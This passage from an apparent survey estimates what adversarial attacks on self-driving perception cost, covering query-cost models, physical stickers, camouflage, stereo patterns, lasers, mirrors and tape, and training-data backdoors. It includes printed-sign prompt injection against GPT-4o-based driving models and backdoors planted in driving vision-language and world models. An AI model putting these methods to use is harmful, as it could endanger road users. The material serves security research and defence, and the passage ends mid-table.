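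Gilmer and colleagues' strongest example against the distance measure is an attacker who changes nothing and waits for an ordinary input that the model gets wrong. The size of the change is zero, so the attack has zero cost by this measure. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes the attack easier. They also tested a leading defence for images of handwritten digits, designed to withstand small changes. It failed on every image when they made large changes to the background but left the digit readable.

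Ian Goodfellow, one of their team, disagreed with part of this. He argued in the same paper that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The choice between accuracy and robustness should then depend on how often attackers are present, which Raff and colleagues call p. In one comparison, a robust model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

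The main reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that small perturbations are meant to test robustness, not to describe real crimes. Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues accept that the distance model is "highly limited", and add in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. But they give other reasons to look for worst-case failures. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search might find it. If a capable attacker tries to make the system fail and cannot, that is strong evidence that it will not fail by chance. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) applies the argument to self-driving cars, whose worst-case behaviour may be worth studying even if nobody would try to cause a crash.

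Mangal and colleagues call resistance to small changes a minimum requirement for a model in a safety-critical system. Carlini and colleagues likewise think a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. That seems right for an attacker who can edit the input freely. It is less certain on a road, because a car's model could fail only on patterns that no physical object can produce. Mangal and colleagues themselves say the distance model is too strong, because it lets the attacker control every part of the input. They also say it is too weak, because real attackers may make large changes.

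The reply justifies the research, but it does not show that ε measures cost. A failure within a small perturbation budget can be expensive to bring about, and robustness within that budget does not protect against cheap, conspicuous attacks. The argument about chance also works in only one direction, since a failure that takes an elaborate search to find may never occur by accident.

### Queries at different prices

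Attackers who cannot see inside a model are limited by the number of times they can query it. An early attack of this kind needed more than 100,000 queries per image, and later attacks cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Most of this research gives every query equal weight.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this misstates the cost of attacking a security system. A social network does not mind harmless uploads, but it may suspend an account after several banned ones. They propose this formula:

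cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, c_0 is the base cost of each query, Q_flagged is the number of queries that the system flags as bad, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flagged query. In every existing attack measured, at least half of the queries were flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues then compared two attacks on a commercial detector of sexual images. The older attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. Their redesigned version needed 311, 79 of them flagged. The older attack costs less by the usual measure, the total number of queries, but under the formula the new one costs less if a flag adds more than about 0.92 times the basic cost of a query. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, the older attack uses up 25 accounts and the new one 12. Based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, the researchers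 guess that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

In much of their work they simplify further and set c_0 to zero. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) shows that this can leave out most of the attacker's cost. Some attacks designed to avoid flags make about a million ordinary queries for every hundred flagged ones. If an account lasts for ten violations or 2,400 posts, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts and the ordinary ones about 400. Salmani and colleagues therefore assume a flagged query costs c* times as much as an ordinary one, choose c* to suit the application, and design the attack around that ratio. In some settings this reduced the total cost or the size of the change to the input by up to 40% compared with earlier methods.

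Both formulas assign the same cost to every flagged query. This is doubtful because defenders notice patterns. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert them. The cost per flagged query probably stays low for a while, then jumps when a defender investigates or blocks the attacker.

A content filter penalises failed attempts to deceive it, but in driving the successful queries may be the expensive ones. A car that is not deceived drives on and nobody notices, whereas a successful test on a public road could cause a crash or bring the police. Salmani and colleagues say their method works almost unchanged when the price ratio is below 1, so it could cover this case. An attacker who owns a car of the same model could also test attacks on it in private, and the main costs would then be the car and the time.

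An attack developed on a substitute model makes no queries to the target, so its query cost is zero, but the attacker must still build the substitute and accept a lower chance of success.

### Attackers who want a profit

The attacker of Dalvi and colleagues already compares cost with gain, but every delivered message is worth the same. Kireev and colleagues let the gain vary. They study data in tables, such as records of payments, where a distance makes little sense. Nobody can say whether changing a payment's device from an Android phone to an iPhone is a "small" change, but it has a price. If c(x, x′) is the cost of turning record x into x′ and g(x′) is what the attacker earns if x′ gets through, the attacker goes ahead only if

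g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

where τ is the smallest profit worth the trouble. This amounts to a separate budget of g − τ for each target. With τ at zero, an evasion that costs $300 is worth attempting on a $2,000 fraud and not on a $200 one.

Kireev and colleagues found that training a model against attackers with one fixed budget could leave it weaker against attackers who prefer valuable targets. Training it against attackers who seek a profit gave good protection against both kinds of attacker.

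They also show that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's cost. A system that withstands attackers who must pay $500 per evasion also withstands attackers who must pay more. Published experiments cannot establish a lower bound, because someone may find a cheaper way. A researcher who carries out an attack for $100 has shown that it costs at most $100 for someone with similar skill.

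The cost in the inequality covers a single attack and excludes development. If D is the development cost and u the cost per use, as before, an attacker who gains g per use profits over n uses only if n × (g − u) is greater than D. At the invented prices of $50,000 for development and $20 per use, an attacker who gains $70 per use has to succeed 1,000 times to break even.

Other concerns can go into the gain if the analyst can express them in money. For example, a 5% chance of a $20,000 penalty reduces the expected gain by $1,000. Attacks on cars may bring in no income, so an analyst who counts only money would set g close to zero. The model would then predict no attacks, but that prediction would apply only to attackers who want money.

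### A limit on altered training data

All these models describe evasion, and Dalvi and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the training data. In poisoning, the developer's training process stands between the attacker's choice of data and the finished model, so the usual formula is an optimisation problem with a second one inside it:

choose P to maximise G(θ*), subject to |P| ≤ m

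where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ; T ∪ P)

T is the clean training data, and P is a set of at most m poisoned items. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the developer looks for the parameters θ that minimize the loss L. G measures how well the resulting model achieves the attacker's goal. For a backdoor in a sign classifier, G could be the share of stop signs with the trigger that the model classifies as speed limit signs, minus a penalty for errors on ordinary signs that would reveal the attack. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker may also alter each image by at most ε.

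A model that learns only an average shows how the limits interact. Suppose it trains on 1,000 clean numbers with an average of 10, and the attacker wants it to learn 11. If the developer accepts values up to 30, the attacker must add 53 numbers at that limit, about 5% of the enlarged dataset. If the developer rejects anything above 20, the attacker must add 112. A stricter check on each item therefore raises the number of items the attacker must supply. With a million clean numbers and a limit of 30, the share stays at about 5%, but the attacker needs more than 52,000 items.

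The inner problem is easy to solve for an average but takes a lot of computation for a large network, because in principle the attacker has to retrain the network to evaluate each candidate for P. In practice attackers approximate, often with a smaller substitute model, and their attack may be worse than the formula allows. Unlike an average, a network can also learn a special response to a few unusual inputs without changing much elsewhere, so the share of data that a real attack requires has to be found by experiment.

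The limit m does not measure the attacker's cost. Adding 53 pictures to an open dataset might take an afternoon. If a car maker's selection let through only one staged recording in a hundred, the attacker would have to stage about 5,300 to get 53 accepted.

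## Experiments that fool sensors and perception on the road

An attacker on the street has to alter the scene or send a signal to the sensor, because they cannot edit the image inside a car's camera. Both methods take materials, time and skill. Experiments with real sensors show what researchers needed for such attacks, which is only an upper bound on what an attacker would need. Most of these experiments test one part of perception rather than a whole car.

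### One pattern for many views

NIST's example of stickers on a stop sign comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2018), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues. The stickers had to keep working as the car approached. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so a camera that takes 20 pictures a second photographs the sign about every 70 centimetres.

The usual solution is to optimise the pattern over a large collection of views:

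choose δ to minimise: average over i of L(f(view_i(x, δ)), t) + λ × R(δ)

Here x is the object, δ is the pattern, and view_i(x, δ) is a picture of the object with the pattern on it under condition i (a particular distance, angle and light). The loss L is small when the model f gives the wrong answer t that the attacker wants. R penalises patterns that a printer cannot reproduce or that look too strange, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In each round, a computer produces the pictures, runs the model on them and adjusts the pattern to lower the average loss.

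Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign that made a classifier label it as a speed-limit sign in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. They had trained the classifier themselves and knew everything about it.

Tuning an attack to more views takes more work, but it makes the result reusable. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs that mislead a drone about where to land. Signs tuned to each image separately succeeded on 84.35% of those images but on only 48.44% of new ones. A sign tuned to many images together succeeded on 72.75% of them and 71.38% of new ones. An attacker who cannot predict exactly what the camera will see is therefore better off tuning a sign to many images.

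### Camouflage for a whole car

Stickers cover a small part of an object, and many driving systems combine several cameras. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked models that merge six camera images into a bird's-eye view, a grid of the ground around the car whose cells hold numbers describing what is there. The models use this grid to detect vehicles.

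Camouflage from earlier research on single-camera detectors worked poorly against such models. In simulation, one model had an average precision of 0.618 on a normally painted car and at least 0.559 on the same car in each of five earlier camouflage designs. Average precision reaches 1 when a model finds every object without false alarms.

Lyu and colleagues simulated each scene with and without the target car, then subtracted one grid from the other to isolate the car's effect. They optimised the car's paintwork to shrink that difference, so that the grid would look as if the car were absent. The car accounts for only about 3% of the grid, so they restricted the calculation to the area around it. The model's score fell to 0.191 with this restriction, but only to 0.612 without it.

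The optimisation used 2,500 simulated samples, full knowledge of one model and about 20 hours on an 80 GB graphics processor. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $40. The whole project must have used more processor time, since the researchers also compared different settings. They then printed the camouflage, stuck it onto a full-size Audi and photographed the car with a six-camera platform. They don't say what the printing cost or how long the work took, but the printing or the labour alone could easily have cost more than $40.

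In the photographs, the camouflage hid the car from the model it was designed for in 49.60% of the cases where that model had detected the car in normal paint. The average for three other models was 51.18%, compared with about 36% for the best earlier design. Lyu and colleagues call this a black-box result, but the attacker still has to know that the target uses a bird's-eye view, and one of the three models is a smaller version of the original target.

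Half of the photographs also does not mean half of the encounters on a road, because object tracking may fill the gaps between frames. In simulation, average precision ranged from 0.001 to 0.641 depending on distance and angle, and the highest figure is no worse than the model's overall score on a normally painted car. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the changing angle. A fixed texture shifts the car's estimated position a little in each frame, so a parked car can seem to move, and the planner may brake hard for no reason.

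Each camouflage fits one shape of vehicle, so an attacker has to repeat the optimisation to hide a different type. Defending by blurring the images or compressing them as JPEGs left most of the effect in place, and the heaviest compression lowered the score under attack from 0.191 to 0.113. Retraining on 500 camouflaged samples worked much better for some models than for others. It raised the main model's score to 0.615, but a small version of the same model only went from 0.381 to 0.416. A retrained model may also fail against an attacker who optimises a new pattern for it.

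### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

A stereo camera estimates distance from two images taken side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted. The distance is then

Z = f × B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With an invented focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away.

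Stripes are hard to match because they look alike. If the pattern repeats every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match as well as the correct shift of 30, so the software may place the object at 15 metres or 7.5 metres.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used this weakness to control the apparent distance of real obstacles. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They found similar errors in two classical algorithms, three learned models and a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR. In a test with a real vehicle, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. At a controlled test site, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can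 trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026).

The attack needs no optimisation against a model, so it avoids most of the computing and much of the expertise that camouflage requires. An attacker presumably still needs some knowledge of the camera to control the false distance precisely, since the error depends on f and B. Fences and other regular objects can cause the same error by accident, so developers have a reason to fix the weakness even if they expect no attackers.

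Researchers disagree about how simple the pattern can be. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested plain repetition inside a small patch and found almost no effect, with an estimated distance of 7.1 metres against a true distance of 7. It therefore used a more structured arrangement of stripes, which the attacker has to optimise. The University of Florida, however, states that a small pattern in the right place can be enough. Differences in the patterns, cameras or models might explain the conflict. How simple the pattern can be affects the attacker's cost because it determines whether the attacker has to optimise the pattern at all.

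*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searches among types of pattern instead of adjusting every pixel. In its physical test, a ground vehicle approached the patches from 10 metres to 2 metres. The vehicle had no LiDAR, so the researchers calculated the reference distances from images, which is a weaker check than measuring them. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) uses a more elaborate attack, covering a whole object with an optimised texture that makes its depth blend into the background.

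Systems that estimate depth from a single camera cannot make this matching error, but other patterns mislead them. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks Against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng et al. (2024) caused depth errors of more than 10 metres with textures printed for model vehicles.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not stop their attack, so they designed a new defence that compares the similarity scores of possible matches to detect ambiguous cases and suppress the false depth. For learned models, they changed the models rather than adding striped examples to the training data.

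### Printed text as a command

Vision-language models can process text in images, which gives an attacker a new way to mislead a car. Burbano and colleagues tested this on DriveLM, a research system in which such a model answers questions about six camera images and then selects an action. They added a legible sign to the scene and counted how often the model selected the attacker's intended action.

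They developed the signs in two stages. Another language model first generated short texts, using the target's responses to generate more. An optimiser then searched for the best combination of text and colours. The signs succeeded on 81.8% of the images used to develop them with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, and on 54.7% with InternVL, a smaller model with public weights.

Results on new images were almost the same, at 81.92% for GPT-4o and 51.25% for InternVL. On unaltered images, GPT-4o chose the attacker's preferred action 2.08% of the time and InternVL 33.08%, so the signs added about 80 percentage points for GPT-4o and 18 for InternVL.

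Burbano and colleagues also printed signs on paper and tested them on a small robotic car with an obstacle in front of it. GPT-4o gave the command to move forward in 87.76% of the tests with the sign on the obstacle and in 92.50% with the sign beside it. InternVL did so in 54.29% and 42.14%, respectively. In one case, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned a possible collision, but the model still gave the command.

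This attacker does not see inside the model but knows the system's task and standing instructions. Burbano and colleagues think these may appear in product documents or leak. The attacker otherwise needs only paid queries to GPT-4o and a workstation with one graphics card to run InternVL. The researchers considered only ten texts per search to limit the number of queries.

The sign's wording mattered more than its graphic design. In a drone-tracking task with GPT-4o, well-chosen text in plain colours worked in 86.54% of cases, while badly chosen text in optimised colours never worked. People can read the sign too, so the risk of being noticed may be a greater burden for this attacker than the price of equipment. The attack also worked in Chinese and Spanish, which fewer bystanders might understand.

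Both models were general-purpose products not trained specifically to drive, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial car. The researchers discussed defences but tested none. One was to filter out text in the scene, but they point out that a car sometimes has to obey an unfamiliar sign, such as one held up by a road worker.

### Light aimed at cameras

A strong light can blind a camera by saturating its sensor. Petit, Stottelaar and Feiri (2015), in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, did this in a laboratory with commodity hardware and proposed software and hardware countermeasures. Later attacks exploit less obvious weaknesses to produce more specific effects.

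**Pulsed light** interferes with high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. Many cameras take several pictures in quick succession, with short exposures for bright areas and long exposures for dark ones, then merge them. This works if the light stays constant. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a flashing light that reached some exposures more than others. The merging software then produced images that were too dark, too bright or low in contrast. The attacker doesn't need to know how the software works or to match the camera's timing exactly.

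The researchers used a low-powered commercial flashlight, placed 2 metres from the camera in most tests. The pulses cut an iPhone 16 Pro's image brightness by at least 80% in 50.0% of frames compared with steady light, but in only 24.9% compared with random flashing. Some other cameras produced brighter images instead. A camera that was not using HDR also lost at least half its image brightness in 27.0% of frames compared with steady light, so HDR is not the only cause.

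Domeke and colleagues parked a car fitted with openpilot and put the light 3 metres in front of its camera. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23.0% of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter. Openpilot normally displayed a blocked path when an object stood in front of the car, but during the attack it displayed no path. The researchers did not observe openpilot's internal perception or planning, or test the attack while the car was driving.

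The cheap equipment has strict limits. In simulation at 4 metres, the strongest source lowered brightness by 80.2% at night but changed it by only 3.5% in daylight. The effect also fell sharply beyond about 10 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds.

The researchers' defence discards any exposure that does not fit the others. In a simulated test with three exposures, it identified the corrupted one in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The typical error in brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. However, the researchers corrupted only the longest exposure. Their unoptimised program also took about 109 milliseconds per image, while a camera that takes 20 pictures a second allows only 50 milliseconds for each.

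An attacker can use **projected light** to put a pattern on an object without touching it, or send a pattern straight into a camera lens. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) projects patterns onto objects to mislead a depth model. It optimises the patterns on the physical setup, so the attacker doesn't need an accurate simulation of the projector but must run trials in the real world. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) uses lens flare and automatic exposure to create false objects or change real ones. *DoubleStar* (2021) applies a similar idea to stereo cameras. Two projectors cause glare in the two images, the software treats the glare as one object, and a false obstacle appears close to the camera even though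 the projectors are 9 metres away. Apruzzese and colleagues noted that some suitable projectors cost a few hundred dollars.

**Infrared light** is invisible to people, but a camera sensor can register some of it if the filter in front does not block it completely. The camera may then record a light or colour that nobody on the street can see, which lowers the attacker's risk of being noticed. In Domeke and colleagues' comparison of earlier attacks, however, infrared attacks require studying the particular camera beforehand, while simple blinding does not. Khan and colleagues used infrared for the camera part of their simulated attack on a camera and a LiDAR.

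**Laser beams** can also put coloured streaks across an image or mislead a camera about traffic lights. The traffic-light attack exploits the camera's rolling shutter, which reads one row of pixels after another, so a flickering laser affects only some rows. According to Domeke and colleagues, this also requires studying the camera in advance and, in some versions, precise timing. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes a defence that looks for unusual colours and shapes. Running on a compact computer, it detected over 90% of laser attacks. The researchers also found that even a fixed beam could disturb the fusion of camera and LiDAR data.

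### Lasers and mirrors against LiDAR

LiDAR measures distance by timing how long a pulse of light takes to return, so an attacker who sends light at the right moment can create a false reading. The timing has to be precise because light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. The pulse goes out and back, so an error of 7 nanoseconds moves a point by about a metre.

The opposite attack makes real objects disappear. Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* describes how researchers put a laser beside the road, about 15 feet (4.6 metres) from moving vehicles and robots. They deleted the LiDAR data for fixed obstacles and walking pedestrians, and could follow a slow-moving vehicle with basic camera equipment. The technology was simple, and the information it requires about a sensor is usually public. Keeping the laser synchronized with the sensor and pointed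 at a moving target was harder. Attacks from greater distances would require better equipment.

Mirrors avoid the timing problem. A mirror sends the LiDAR's pulse in another direction, but the sensor assumes that light travels in a straight line, so it can record an object where there is none or miss the mirror's surface. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) presents mirrors as a low-cost alternative to 3D-printed objects and other expensive custom-made items. A fixed mirror gives the attacker less control, because it cannot adapt to a car that arrives from an unexpected direction, and it leaves evidence behind.

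### Sound, electromagnetic interference and radar

**Sound** can disturb motion sensors. A typical gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating part, and sound at the right pitch can shake that part until the sensor reports a rotation that is not happening. Some cameras use a gyroscope to steady the picture, so a false reading can blur the image sent to perception. The attacker needs a loudspeaker and enough volume at the sensor, which the car's body and road noise make harder to achieve. In USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), Han and Kim report steering drones into a target area 10 metres in radius with over 85% success, but they assume that the attacker can already add false gyroscope readings, so their study leaves out the effort this step takes.

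**Electromagnetic interference** can disrupt a sensor through its electronics. Wires and circuits can act as antennas, so a strong radio signal can induce voltages that a camera records as changes in brightness. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic demonstrated this in 2022 on CCD image sensors. Most car cameras use CMOS sensors instead, so the result may not apply to them. An attacker needs a signal generator, an amplifier and an antenna. The signal weakens quickly with distance, and metal shielding weakens it further.

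**Radar** can mistake another transmitter's signal for its own echo. Many car radars send a signal whose frequency rises steadily, and calculate distance from the difference in frequency between the outgoing signal and the echo. By sending a false echo with the right difference, an attacker can make an object appear at a chosen distance. The attacker needs a transmitter for the same frequency band and has to imitate the radar's signal closely, which fits Gupta and Passerone's rating of "medium to high" capability.

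### Tape and scratches on the sensor

An attacker who can touch the car needs much less equipment. At VehicleSec in August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a "perspective-shift" attack on both LiDAR and cameras. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, explains that the attacker puts a particular kind of tape over the sensor. He adds that both sensors are accessible from outside and that drivers seldom check them. The attacker's main difficulties are therefore reaching the sensors and not being seen. Laskov gives no price, success rate or tested defence.

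*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) shows that scratches on a lens can create flare that changes estimated distances. The attack worked on a stereo camera even when only one lens was scratched, so the clean second image did not correct the error. The researchers tested three defences. Removing the flare reduced the error but could also remove real parts of the scene. General image enhancement sometimes made the error larger. Retraining the model on attacked images failed once the researchers optimised the scratches against the retrained model, which supports the doubt about retraining as a defence against camouflage. The researchers suggest that a car should inspect its optics directly.

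An altered sign can affect every car that passes, whereas an attacker who tampers with cars directly has to visit each one. The materials for tampering may still be cheaper.

### What the experiments report about cost

| Attack | Knowledge assumed | Equipment class | Reported cost | Distance or setting | Success | Cost items not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage (Lyu and colleagues) | Full for one model; type of model for the others | Large graphics processor, printed covering | About 20 hours of computing | Full-size car, photographed from many positions | Car hidden in 51.18% of cases, average of three other models | Printing, labour, trial runs |
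| Stereo pattern (University of Florida) | No optimisation against a model | Projected pattern | None | Real vehicle at a test site | Braking triggered, no rate given | Equipment price, setup time |
| Printed command (Burbano and colleagues) | No access to the model's internals, but knowledge of its instructions | Printer, workstation, paid queries | None in money | Small robotic car | 87.76% and 92.50% with GPT-4o | Price of queries, labour |
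| Pulsed light (Domeke and colleagues) | None of the camera's software | Commercial flashlight | None in money | 3 metres from a parked car | Cone severely darkened in 23.0% of frames | Equipment price, labour, aiming at a moving car |
| LiDAR removal (Laser Focus World) | Public information about the sensor | Laser and camera tracking | None in money | About 4.6 metres, slow vehicles | Obstacles and pedestrians removed, no rate given | Labour, development of the tracking |
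| Tape on a sensor (Laskov) | Not stated | Tape | None | Contact with the car | No rate given | Price, preparation, risk of discovery |

The success figure for camouflage is a share of detections, the one for printed commands is a share of a model's decisions, and the one for pulsed light is a share of video frames. A higher percentage in one row therefore doesn't show that the attack is more likely to affect a journey.

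The only measured cost in the table is 20 hours of computing, probably because computers record their running time automatically. People's working hours go unrecorded unless somebody counts them.

### Cheaper equipment and expensive skill

The evidence for falling prices is indirect because no study here tracks the price of one attack over time. Most of it comes from attacks that replace expensive equipment with simpler equipment. Yahia and colleagues use mirrors instead of custom-made objects, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues use a repeating pattern instead of an optimised texture. A flashlight or a projector costs far less than the $10,000 laser equipment that Chakraborty and Chen cite. But these attacks do not all have the same effect, so a lower price does not always mean that the same attack has become cheaper. For example, a flashlight darkens an image at night, while a laser removes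 a pedestrian from LiDAR data.

Skill is still a bigger obstacle than equipment when the attacker has to aim at a moving car, match a sensor's timing or build a realistic simulation. Test conditions often hide this. Domeke and colleagues could place their light directly in front of a parked car, but an attacker on a road would have to keep it pointed at the camera as the car approached. The LiDAR researchers did aim at moving vehicles, and found aiming and timing harder than getting the equipment.

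Published code can reduce the skill required. Lyu et al., Burbano et al. and Domeke et al. all released code, so a later attacker can skip part of the development that the smartcard evaluators call identification. The attacker still has to adapt the attack to another vehicle, camera or model, which artificial intelligence could make easier. In a keynote at VehicleSec 2026, André Weimerskirch of the security company Block Harbor argued that AI may make attacks easier and less expensive, and so let more people carry them out. To measure such a change, researchers would have to give the same attack to people of different skill levels and record how long each took.

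## Experiments that poison training data

Researchers who test poisoning mostly measure how much poisoned data an attack needs. They usually assume that the attacker can already get altered examples into a developer's training set, although this access may cost more than making the examples.

### How poisoned examples become a backdoor

If poisoned examples make up a share p of the data, training lowers this total:

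total error = (1 − p) × (error on clean examples) + p × (error on poisoned examples)

A model achieves low error on the poisoned examples by learning to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. Clean examples lack the trigger, so this behaviour does not raise the error on them, and ordinary tests do not reveal it. The trigger must be rare, because many correctly labelled examples containing it would teach the model to ignore it.

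A reviewer can spot a wrongly labelled picture by looking at it. Clean-label poison can pass this check, but it takes more preparation and often requires some knowledge of how the developer processes images.

In 2017, Gu and colleagues used mislabeled training images to poison a street-sign classifier, which then read more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their kind of trigger, a small fixed patch, is now the standard baseline for new attacks, but it does much worse on some recent driving models. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it worked in only 20% to 45% of tests, perhaps because the pre-trained image model inside the target suppresses small patches. The 2017 result is a poor guide to how easily an attacker could poison a current system.

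### Lane detection

A lane detector outputs lane boundaries as series of points, so the attacker has no class label to swap. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) redrew the boundaries. They added an unusual arrangement of traffic cones to between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public dataset. They then trained four kinds of lane detector on the poisoned data and measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction the detector implied.

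On test images with the cones, detectors trained on clean data were wrong by 0.8° to 3.1° on average. With 20 poisoned images in the training set, the error was 15.8° to 24.6°, and with 100 it was 20.8° to 25.4°. Most of the effect came from the first 20 images, which are 0.55% of the training set. The researchers tested no number between zero and 20, so fewer than 20 could be enough. Poisoning hardly changed the errors on clean images.

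Their clean-label version works because developers shrink images to a standard size before training. The attacker alters an image so that it looks normal at full size but turns into a different road, with the trigger, when the software shrinks it. A reviewer who checks the full-size image will find the label correct, even though it is wrong for the shrunken image used in training. This version caused average errors of 21.3° to 34.9°. The attacker has to know the shrinking method, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues examined used one of two common methods. An attacker who was unsure could prepare images for each, but would have to insert more of them. A developer could catch the change by inspecting images after shrinking, which the researchers think annotation companies rarely do.

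They also tried the backdoor on two real vehicles. A small unmanned vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and drove into trees beside the road. They published pictures and videos of these trials but no success rate, so it is hard to say how often the attack would work outside the dataset.

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to create triggers that blend into the road. They poisoned 10% of the training images in two datasets, about 360 in TuSimple and about 8,800 in CULane, which has many busy city scenes. The attack made detectors misplace or miss lanes as intended in 81% to 95% of cases on TuSimple and 67% to 76% on CULane, depending on the detector. One poisoned detector also made the intended error in 57 of 100 photographs taken on closed roads, but no vehicle was driven using its output.

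This attacker knows the training set and the type of detector, whereas the attacker in Han and colleagues' study needs to know neither the detector nor its training method. The 10% share is a convention in this research and is probably far more than the attack needs, given the effect of 20 images on the same TuSimple data. However, the two studies measure success differently, so their numbers are not exactly comparable.

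### LiDAR detection

Liao and colleagues describe growing research on backdoors in LiDAR perception. These backdoors work on the same principle as those for cameras, but a point cloud records shape, not colour, so the trigger has to be an object or arrangement with a distinctive outline. Each poisoned scan also needs points that are consistent with the sensor's distance and viewing angle. Producing them probably takes more skill than pasting an object into a photograph.

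Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, describe a trigger that a car could detect by LiDAR. Their simulator gave the driving model ready-made information about its surroundings instead of point clouds, so the results provide evidence about driving decisions but little evidence about LiDAR detectors.

### Language models and end-to-end driving

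Wang and colleagues attacked DriveVLM, a research model that answers questions about a driving scene from six camera images. Their trigger combined graffiti on a wall with a question in a different language from the rest of the training data. The larger version of the model gave the attacker's answer in 75%, 95% and 100% of tests when they poisoned 2.5%, 5% and 10% of the training data. Their summary gives 90% as the success rate when 10% of the data is poisoned, but in their tables 90% is the average across the three poisoning rates. All the success rates are multiples of five, which would fit a test set of only 20 triggered examples, so small differences mean little.

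In the larger model, the language half of the trigger worked alone in 95% of tests on average, and the graffiti half in about 12%. The attacker therefore couldn't rely on graffiti alone, which is cheap, and would also need access to the passenger or the software to control the language of the question that reaches the car's model.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to slow a model down by adding faint reflections to training images and long irrelevant passages to the matching answers. With reflections of a bicycle, the attack's success rate rose from about 3% when they poisoned 5% of the images to about 71% when they poisoned 20%. The table behind these figures gives identical results for two different kinds of added text at three of the four poisoning rates, so the general rise is better supported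 than any single figure. In one setting, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. The researchers did not measure whether the longer answers would delay a car's braking.

Poisoning 2.5% of the training data was enough for the attack triggered by a change of language, while poisoning 5% achieved almost nothing for the attack triggered by a reflection. The models differ, but a faint and varied reflection is presumably also harder to learn than a change of language.

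*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) poisons a video world model, which predicts the next few frames of a driving scene and passes its internal prediction to a planner. The attacker inserts an oncoming delivery rider into the first four frames of a clip and leaves the next four unaltered, so the model learns that this rider vanishes. Both halves of the clip look ordinary, and the attacker does not alter the data that trains the planner.

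Shuai and colleagues counted a test as a success when the model erased the rider and the planned path also continued ahead. This happened in 12.5% of tests with a clean model, 70.0% with 2.5% poisoning and 86.2% with 5%. A rider in blue triggered the same behaviour in 24.6% of tests and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, so the backdoor might be noticed in normal traffic. They judged only the planned paths and did not test whether a simulated car following them would crash.

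Chen and colleagues used the movements of two other cars to trigger a backdoor in end-to-end driving models in a simulator. They poisoned 10% of the recorded drives, changing the actions and rewards in them. With the trigger present, the poisoned models failed to complete 56% to 100% of their trips, depending on the trigger and the difficulty of the roads. Clean models failed to complete 0% to 23% of their trips.

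The early poisoned models reacted to any traffic that resembled the trigger. Adding an equal number of near-miss examples, which showed correct driving in similar traffic, cut failures in such traffic from 78–100% to 9–13% on the medium and hard roads. It also doubled the material that the attacker has to insert. Larger shares of poison, up to 40%, made the attack stronger but worsened ordinary driving, which a developer could notice.

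| Study | Model | Amount of poison | Result with the trigger | What the attacker needs on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
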